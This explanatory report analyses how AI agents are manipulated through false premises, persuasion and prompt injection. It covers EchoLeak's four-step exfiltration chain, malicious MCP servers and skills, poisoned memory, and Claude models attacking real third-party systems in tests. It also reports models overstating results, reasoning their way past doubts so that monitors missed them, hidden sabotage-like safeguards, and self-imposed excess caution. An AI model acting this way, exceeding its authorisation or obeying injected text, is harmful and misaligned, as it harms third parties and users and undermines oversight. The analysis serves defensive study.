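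The hackers' software also broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a password, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation. The software kept track of the attack as a whole.

It is unclear how much the cover story and the splitting each contributed, because Anthropic published neither the hackers' prompts nor the rate at which Claude refused them. Splitting alone doesn't explain Claude's compliance very well. The tasks in the report include creating a hidden user account and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. A security tester might do the first to show what an intruder could do, but the second is hard to explain as defensive work. Claude also kept track of its operations across sessions lasting several days, according to the report. At least some instances therefore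 had evidence that didn't fit the story, and either the story explained it away or the model gave it too little weight.

Claude also gave the hackers false information. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

### Persuasion experiments

At least for simple claims, experiments can show what would have happened without the lie, which an investigation of a real attack cannot do. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, both of which it often refuses to do. The techniques were seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers.

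For each principle, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were similar in length, tone and context, but only one prompt in each pair used the principle. In the authority prompts, the user said someone had promised that the model would help. That person was either Andrew Ng, a world-famous AI developer, or Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. The researchers ran 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and version, and used another model to judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied. The average compliance rate was 33.3% without the principles and 72.0% with them.

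In a larger set of 70,000 conversations covering more insults and drugs, compliance rose by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 39 in the main experiment. The effect was weaker in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, where the principles raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the rest, the rates were already too close to 0% or 100% to show an effect.

These models are now old, but Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on newer ones in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked about six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination, 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically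 significant.

| Principle | 2025: insult | 2025: lidocaine | 2026: six substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
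| Social proof (others do it) | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

The newer percentages don't show how often these models help with dangerous requests in general, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. They graded answers as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and according to PsyPost the 35.3% and 51.3% figures count compliance "in some capacity".

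The first figure in each cell is for the version without the principle. Across these versions, GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time in 2025, so incidental differences in wording could evidently matter more than the persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of the principles.

The experiments are only partial evidence about false premises. Praise, for instance, isn't a premise. Even if the claim about Andrew Ng were true, it would give the model no good reason to comply, because a famous developer's promise doesn't make a drug recipe safer to hand out. In an authority prompt from 2026, the model had to imagine being a chemistry student whom Marie Curie approaches with a question. Curie died in 1934, so the model can hardly have taken this for a fact about its user. The researchers' tentative explanation is that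 models learn from human writing that people tend to defer to experts.

GTG-1002's cover story was different because it would have justified much of the work if true. A model with better judgement could learn to ignore a famous name, but it still could not determine by judgement alone whether someone who plausibly claims to be a security tester has the owner's permission.

### When the operator supplies the false premise

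The people in charge can also give a model a false premise by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

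Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and find a secret piece of information. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave it access. An outside company had built the environment (Irregular, according to SC Media). None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its products.

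| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through software that the target would install | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
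| Internal research model | The test software shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Another contestant's target in a replica of the internet |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
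| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic examined the reasoning that Opus 4.6 wrote between actions. In 87% of these passages, the model treated what it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in 1% it considered that the machines might belong to an unrelated third party. It never described the environment as simulated or questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic then replayed the record of the incident, stopped it at various points and asked the model what it was attacking. In 79% of its answers, the model said the systems had been built for the exercise, and in 21% it said they were real systems whose owners were taking part. It never said they most likely belonged to an unrelated third party. The model had also tried to abandon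 the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this.

These figures record what the model stated, which may not be what it believed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. One reason for caution is that Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the question promised that the model's operators would not read the answer.

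Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. It calls one *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

### Separating the false premise from bad judgement

No outsider manipulated these models, so the incidents are useful for studying how much of the harm came from the false statement about the internet. In experiments, Anthropic took the record of an incident, edited the evidence at a point shortly before a harmful action, and let the model continue from there.

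The false premise clearly mattered for Mythos 5. When the edited record included an unambiguous statement that the model was connected to a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. When the researchers added a statement that the company was real to the internal research model's reasoning, that model backed off in every run, compared with 5.5% of runs without any edit.

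But even without being told, the models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record, and the copy judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. At one point it noticed that PyPI's bot protection suggested the real internet, and that uploading malware there would be wrong. At the next step, it decided that the internet was probably simulated and carried on.

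Doubt did not reliably stop Mythos 5 either. Shortly before the model settled on its plan, the researchers added signs that the environment was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the environment might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. This is the strongest evidence for recklessness, since the model's behaviour stayed the same when its stated premise changed.

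Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It inferred that it had permission to interact with the company's system because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names were similar, but nobody had given it permission. It already described the company as real, so adding an official registration record for the company's website barely changed how often it continued to interact with the system (67% of runs, compared with 69% before). Adding a notice from the system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

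The premise that there was no internet access may have made these inferences easier, because it implied that anything within reach was part of the exercise. The experiments cannot show what would have happened if the original prompts had been accurate, since they all start partway through an incident that had already gone wrong. A separate case suggests that accurate access settings would not have been enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of such actions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, even though the model had internet access by design. In September, Anthropic had not yet analysed that case in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate the other four cases independently.

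Anthropic also built simulated exercises with no permitted solution and tested whether models would take a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, which makes the rates hard to interpret. The rule they seem to have followed, "take harmful actions if this is only a simulation", is still worrying because it also has the form "do X if C". An attacker could try to trigger it by making a real target look like a test.

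### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning can lead a model to find a contradiction in the letter or look something up. But the reasoning itself adds no evidence about the applicant's cooker, and it can produce a more elaborate defence of a conclusion that was already wrong.

The persuasion experiments give some support to the hopeful view. In 2025, the principles raised compliance by 39 percentage points on GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before it answers. In 2026, they raised it by 16 points on the three reasoning models. These newer models sometimes identified the technique in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". However, the experiments used different models and requests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The second experiment does show that reasoning didn't make the models immune.

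Follow-up questions in Anthropic's tests also sometimes led to better answers, by raising questions the models had not reliably asked themselves. Opus 4.7 initially claimed 75% of the time that it had permission to attack the company. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. When asked whether its reading of the evidence had been biased, the internal research model always agreed at least partly, and in 28% of its answers it also changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

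The same model provides the best evidence on the other side. After its target disappeared, it used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and ran tests to find out. It concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. A fresh copy that saw the evidence one piece at a time judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. Some of the evidence was mixed. For example, some replies had come back implausibly fast. Even so, the long deliberation did worse than short, separate judgements.

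Further questioning sometimes made Mythos 5 more dismissive of risk. When it admitted a small chance of real-world harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, although it had received no new information.

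Part of the trouble may come from the model's accumulated actions rather than from reasoning itself. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it came last in the model's input, but in only 40% when three rounds of the model's own activity followed it. GTG-1002's campaign is consistent with this. Claude worked for days on tasks that should have cast doubt on the cover story, and according to the Anthropic report, the company's detection uncovered the attack, not any objection from the model. None of these tests varied the length of the reasoning while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much length itself matters.

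Models that reason at length also differ in their tendency toward self-justification, so longer reasoning doesn't have to lead to it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

Written reasoning can pass a false premise on to other systems, too. Anthropic tested a monitor, built on another Claude model, that checks records of an agent's work for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool requests and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, though. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't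 noticed the harm and written about it.

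## Who can write to the model, and what they have done

Anyone who wants to give an agent an order or a false premise needs a way to get text into the model's input. The table lists the main channels, starting with those that developers intend to have the most authority.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Ordinary check | What a writer can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and policy | The model's developer | The developer's internal review | Influence over every customer's system |
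| System prompt | Staff and suppliers of the organisation that runs the agent (the operator) | Logins and review of changes | Control of every conversation with that agent |
| User's messages | Anyone with an account, or anyone at all for a public chatbot | Login and terms of service | Whatever the agent can do for that user |
| Tool descriptions and skills | Their publishers, and anyone who takes over a publisher's account or web address | Marketplace review, if there is any | Influence over every agent that loads them |
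| Documents and web pages | Anyone who can send an email, fill in a form or publish a page | Spam filters and attack detectors | Data the agent can read and actions it can take during the task |
| Stored memory | The model, working from any of the text above | Login to the account that holds it | Influence over later tasks |
| Messages from other agents | Other models, and whoever has manipulated them | Login of the sending agent | The same as for documents, with a chance to spread further |

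Models follow this ranking only roughly, because they judge text partly by its style. Software also often puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, so text from an outside publisher can appear alongside the operator's.

Developers, operators and users are all allowed to write to the model, and any of them can misuse that permission without disguising their text.

### Developers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made it less effective at helping people build advanced language models. Anthropic wanted to keep competitors from using it to develop rival systems, which its terms of service already prohibited, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). The product notified users when a question about biology or computer security triggered a safeguard, but when a request for AI research triggered one,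 it gave them worse help without notifying them.

Anthropic seems to have disclosed the restriction in the system card, the technical document it published with the model. The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* quotes a passage about it from the card, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation did not disclose it. Even with that disclosure, a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", withdrew the hidden safeguards on 10 June and promised visible ones. It denies having trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work.

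Anthropic was responsible for the model and chose this behaviour, so nobody manipulated it. But Anthropic's customers were relying on a system that the company had quietly adjusted, and they could not have discovered the change by checking their own passwords and permissions.

### The system prompt

Organisations can guard a system prompt the same way as software code, by requiring staff to log in before changing it and having a colleague review the change.

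On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, described this as an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI did not name anyone or publish the wording. Grok also gave users an explanation, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a chatbot is not a reliable source on this because language models often make things up.

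Grok's replies to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that whoever changed Grok had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended.

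That mistake probably limited the damage. Users noticed the same day, and the replies appeared to have stopped by the next. If the new prompt had slanted only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. Grok's replies were also only text, whereas an employee with the same access to the benefits office's system prompt could have changed who gets paid.

The instruction to Grok arrived in its genuine system prompt, so nobody had to deceive the model, and even a model that could identify the source of every word would have obeyed. The failure was conventional, because an employee was able to skip a review that the company's rules required. The employee thereby gained control over the instructions given to a chatbot that answered the public.

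Afterwards, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised new checks on employees' changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Earlier, in February 2025, an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. A co-founder said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Users could read the prompt that time and found the line, and xAI removed it.

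The operator can also do this to itself by accident. On 7 July 2025, an xAI update brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If both accounts are right, the operator's error made the chatbot easier for its users to manipulate.

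### Users and employees

A login does not stop a user who lies about the purpose of a request, as the GTG-1002 hackers did.

Employees may also build their own agents. Many of these run on their creator's account, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). The article's figures come from the vendor Nudge Security and cover its own customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can access whatever the manager can, and may keep that access after the manager changes roles.

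If an AI agent acts under a manager's account, an outsider who gets text into the agent's input can use the manager's access, and the company's logs will show the manager's name. A dishonest manager could take advantage of the same logs by having the agent copy customer records and then blaming a prompt injection.

### Tool descriptions and skills

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, with a written description of each. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. In both cases, the publisher's words go into the model's input. If the benefits office installed a skill for reading scanned quotes, the skill's publisher could use one line to tell the assistant that quotes from a certain shop need no checking.

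Ox Security, a company that sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from the Python repository PyPI, from npm, its counterpart for JavaScript, and from collections of MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reported the results:

| Share of components that Ox flagged as suspicious | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
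| Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads it | 16% | 0% |

Of the flagged skills, 44% also told agents to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these components. Comparing versions often wouldn't help either, because 82% of the flagged MCP servers were already malicious in the first version Ox saw. For 67%, the code ran on the publisher's infrastructure, where customers cannot inspect it.

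These are shares of flagged components, so they describe what suspicious skills and servers contain, not how common such components are. Estimates of their prevalence depend on what is counted. Snyk (2026), another vendor, found a critical security issue in about 13% of 3,984 skills. Straiker, also a vendor, judged about 5% of the skills it analysed on the ClawHub marketplace to be malicious or in a dangerous grey area. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because an honest author can publish a skill with a critical flaw.

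Marketplaces do little to keep such components out. OX Security reports that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, while GitHub's registry blocked it. npm, a registry for ordinary software, took 15 years to add protections such as two-factor login and proof of where a package came from. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* argues that skills and MCP servers have none of these protections yet.

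An agent can also pick the wrong tool by itself. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can publish a server with a name one character different from a popular server's and wait for agents to install it. Models that write code also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of these names and publish malicious software under it.

### Changes after approval

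Even a careful review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Noma Security, a vendor, argued in a white paper that skills resist later tampering because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. But some MCP servers fetch their newest version every time an agent loads them, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

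In June 2026, a security company demonstrated a way around this by publishing a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions. After the skill passed every check, the company advertised it and then replaced the text at the address. The skill itself did not change, so checking the file again would have found nothing new. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, independently traced parts of the story through GitHub records, but warns that the original account comes from a company that sells security products.

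A user's approval can also carry over to requests it wasn't meant for. Ox tested Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of a type that often contains passwords, and received it without another approval prompt. Anthropic said this was the documented behaviour and that the model's detection of malicious content was not a security boundary, according to the reply that Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* quotes from Ox's summary. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about systems that reuse the result of an earlier check.

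Ownership of an address can also lapse. More than 2% of the 5,095 server addresses in Ox's earlier study no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the original server to any agent that still tried to connect to that address.

### Emails and forms

The attacker needs no account or marketplace listing if an agent reads email. EchoLeak, officially CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's messages and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it in four steps:

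1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. They read like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection detector lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter should remove outside links, but misses an alternative way of writing them.
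4. The employee's software tries to load the image. A rule blocks unknown websites, but a Microsoft service on the approved list passes the request to the attacker's server, with the confidential details still in the address.

The employee clicks on nothing and sees at most a broken image. The email also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer.

Copilot had permission to read everything the employee could read, and the attacker never logged in, so no permission check on the files failed. The link filter and the list of approved websites were deterministic safeguards with gaps, so they would fail every time someone used those gaps.

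Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw discovered in Microsoft's Copilot in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The employee had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak, a later attack on the same product, worked without a click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, which overstates its novelty. Researchers discovered both attacks,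 and neither has any known victims.

Security researchers have described similar attacks on other products. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent look for sensitive data in the user's Gmail and send it to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it could leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. In ForcedLeak, the instructions arrived through a public enquiry form for potential customers. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out as part of an image's web address.

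Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". New detectors change which emails get through, and attackers can change their emails in response.

### Attacks on public websites

EchoLeak shows what an email could have done. Researchers have searched the public web to find out what people actually write for AI systems to read.

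*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts in the Common Crawl web archive. It confirmed 15,300 injections, or about one for every 78,000 addresses. Most were invisible to human visitors and came early in the page, where a model is likely to read them. Many websites don't want AI agents to visit, but agents don't reliably follow the rules that sites post for automated visitors. Some of the injections may therefore come from site owners who are trying to confuse agents or turn them away, rather than rob the agents' users.

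Google searched the same archive for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, many of which were articles about prompt injection. It published its findings in April 2026. SecurityWeek reported that the remaining text included pranks, helpful guidance, attempts to improve a site's search ranking or deter agents, and some malicious attacks. A small number were attempts to make an AI system send out data, in one case a computer's password file. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google writes that it saw no significant amount of advanced attacks and concludes that attackers had not yet used recent research on a large scale.

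That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary web pages in early 2026, but not for every channel. Google left out social media, and the public archive it searched does not contain private emails. A search for known patterns will also miss an attack in new wording, and the EchoLeak email was written to avoid the usual wording.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in which criminals had planted instructions for AI agents on live websites, as reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). One site posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. In text hidden from human readers, the attackers told programming agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed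 agents to treat it as the authoritative version. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models in turn. Four paid for the fake key. False information on the fake DeBank site led two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate it as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one. The sites were real attacks, but the payments took place in Zscaler's tests, so the results don't show that anyone lost money.

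A website whose author means no harm can still lead an AI agent to install harmful software. Some sites publish guidance files that may tell AI agents which software to install. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found 120 domains with guidance files that referred to unclaimed names. Anyone could register one of those names and supply the software.

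An organisation also cannot simply block all hidden text meant for AI systems, because some software projects use it to coordinate their own agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of GitHub, examines both this use and its use by attackers.

### Stored memory

Some agents save notes for later tasks, so manipulation can have effects beyond a single conversation. Suppose a thief writes to the benefits office in an applicant's name with new bank details, and says a caseworker has already confirmed them by phone. The office's assistant makes no payment that day, but it saves the note "New bank details, confirmed by phone." A month later, the applicant asks for help with a broken cooker. The assistant reads its note, but its input no longer includes the letter, which would have shown where the claim came from.

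A saved note is likely to be in the model's own style, so it could influence the model more than the letter did, even though nobody has added any evidence. This is an inference from Ye and colleagues' role probes, which did not test stored memory.

Attackers may be able to use a malicious skill instead of a letter. According to *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, an article by the vendor Obot, such a skill has the same access as the agent that runs it, including access to the agent's persistent memory.

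A model can also mislead itself in this way without an attacker. After users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, Anthropic attributed some of the trouble to "excess caution". During a long task, Claude may write extra rules for itself and keep following them when they no longer serve the user's request. Anthropic found this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, as Infobae reported in November 2026. As a temporary fix, it suggested that users ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needed. A model that keeps following unnecessary rules it wrote itself might also keep following one that an attacker got it to write.

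### Messages from other agents

When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent may be able to identify the sender, but that doesn't show whether someone has manipulated the sender. For instance, if the benefits assistant used an outside agent to summarise medical letters, an instruction hidden in a letter could reach the assistant under that agent's name.

According to Straiker, attackers published malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace and used AI agents to promote them to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skills drained cryptocurrency wallets by exploiting keys stored without encryption and by sending payments through services that the attackers controlled. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers put 1,184 poisoned skills on ClawHub, according to a count by the security group Antiy CERT, cited by Obot.

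The report of drained wallets describes actual losses, though it comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. GTG-1002's intrusions also had real victims. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims, and the swapped skill was a demonstration. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for burglary, because these attacks can leave the user with a normal-looking answer and the employer with no record of the theft.

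One of the largest confirmed losses involving an AI product was a conventional theft that did not require manipulating a model. Customers had given an AI chat tool called Drift access tokens, which work like passwords for software. In 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Help Net Security.

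## How manipulation differs from unauthorised access

The thieves who took Drift's access tokens could use them until someone revoked them. The sender of an EchoLeak email would not have needed stolen credentials, because Copilot already had permission to read the employee's files. EchoLeak is more like two older faults, SQL injection and the confused deputy, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse its legitimate access. Programmers know how to fix both faults, which raises the question of whether the same fixes work on a language model.

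### SQL injection

SQL is the language that most programs use to query a database. Suppose a library's website lets readers search by author. When a reader types "Austen", the program puts the name into a prepared sentence and sends the result to the database:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the name begins and ends. If a reader searches for O'Brien, the database reads the name as "O", tries to parse the rest as SQL, and returns an error. The reader has accidentally put part of her search into the command. An attacker could do this deliberately, following the quotation mark with valid SQL to read, change or delete records that the search page was not meant to reach.

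The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command first, with a gap where the name will go:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database first parses this as a command to look up titles by author. The program then sends "O'Brien" as the value to put in the gap. The database compares the value with the names in its author column and never parses it as SQL, so nothing a reader types can change the command, and the programmer doesn't need to know what attacks look like.

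*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places SQL injection in a family of faults in which a program mistakes data for commands. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls the program. In cross-site scripting, text that one visitor leaves on a website runs as a program in another visitor's browser. Programmers contained these faults by separating data from commands, which worked much better than trying to recognise malicious input.

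A parameterised query stops user input from changing the command, but it doesn't check whether the user is allowed to make the request. If a hospital's website looks up test results by patient number, a visitor could type a stranger's number and get that person's results. The hospital needs an authorisation check to prevent this.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into code a machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records.

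One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. He had no permission to change that file, but the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it open the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the compiler's output was correct when written, and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler permission to write to its home directory. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files, and banning output to the whole directory would have blocked people with good reasons to write there. Tymshare's programmers changed the system so that the compiler could specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.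 When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

In his analysis, the compiler acted with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. A file name identifies a file but carries no permission, so the operating system relied on whatever permission the compiler had.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, the unforgeable ticket that some systems use to store an access matrix. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply another for the file that should receive it. The customer would have no capability for the billing file to supply, so the compiler would never need to judge whether a request was honest.

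### Whether these remedies work for language models

An agent is also a deputy with authority from several sources. In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that security staff should think of it this way. He warns that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text it receives. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can make manipulation rarer and less harmful, but some risk will remain, and an organisation that cannot tolerate it may have to avoid using language models for that task.

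The word "inherently" may be too strong, because some models contain information about whether a command is meant for them, and ASIDE made injections succeed less often by marking data inside the model. But neither finding provides the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and David C's practical conclusion depends only on the lack of that guarantee.

Parameterised queries depend on SQL's grammar, which lets the database determine what a command will do before it receives the value. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. The benefits office also wants an applicant's letter to affect what its assistant does. It needs a language model because ordinary code cannot determine the right action before the letter is read.

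The remedy still works for the link between the assistant and the payment system. If a payment request has separate fields for the case, amount and account, the payment system treats their contents as values and never as commands. But the model chooses those values after reading the letter, so a manipulated model can send a valid request for the wrong payment.

Capabilities help more, because a caseworker's request could come with capabilities for only the cases in that day's post. No letter could then lead the assistant to pay on any other case. But Hardy's solution also relied on the compiler's programmer to decide in advance which capability went with which output, whereas the assistant chooses based on what it reads. If it holds capabilities for 30 cases, a letter about one of them could get it to pay on another. The office could avoid this by running the assistant separately for each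 case, with only that case's capability. An applicant could still manipulate it into paying her when it should have refused.

### The same payment by two routes

Suppose the office allows one payment a year for a cooker, unless a caseworker agrees to an exception. An applicant who received one in March wants another £180.

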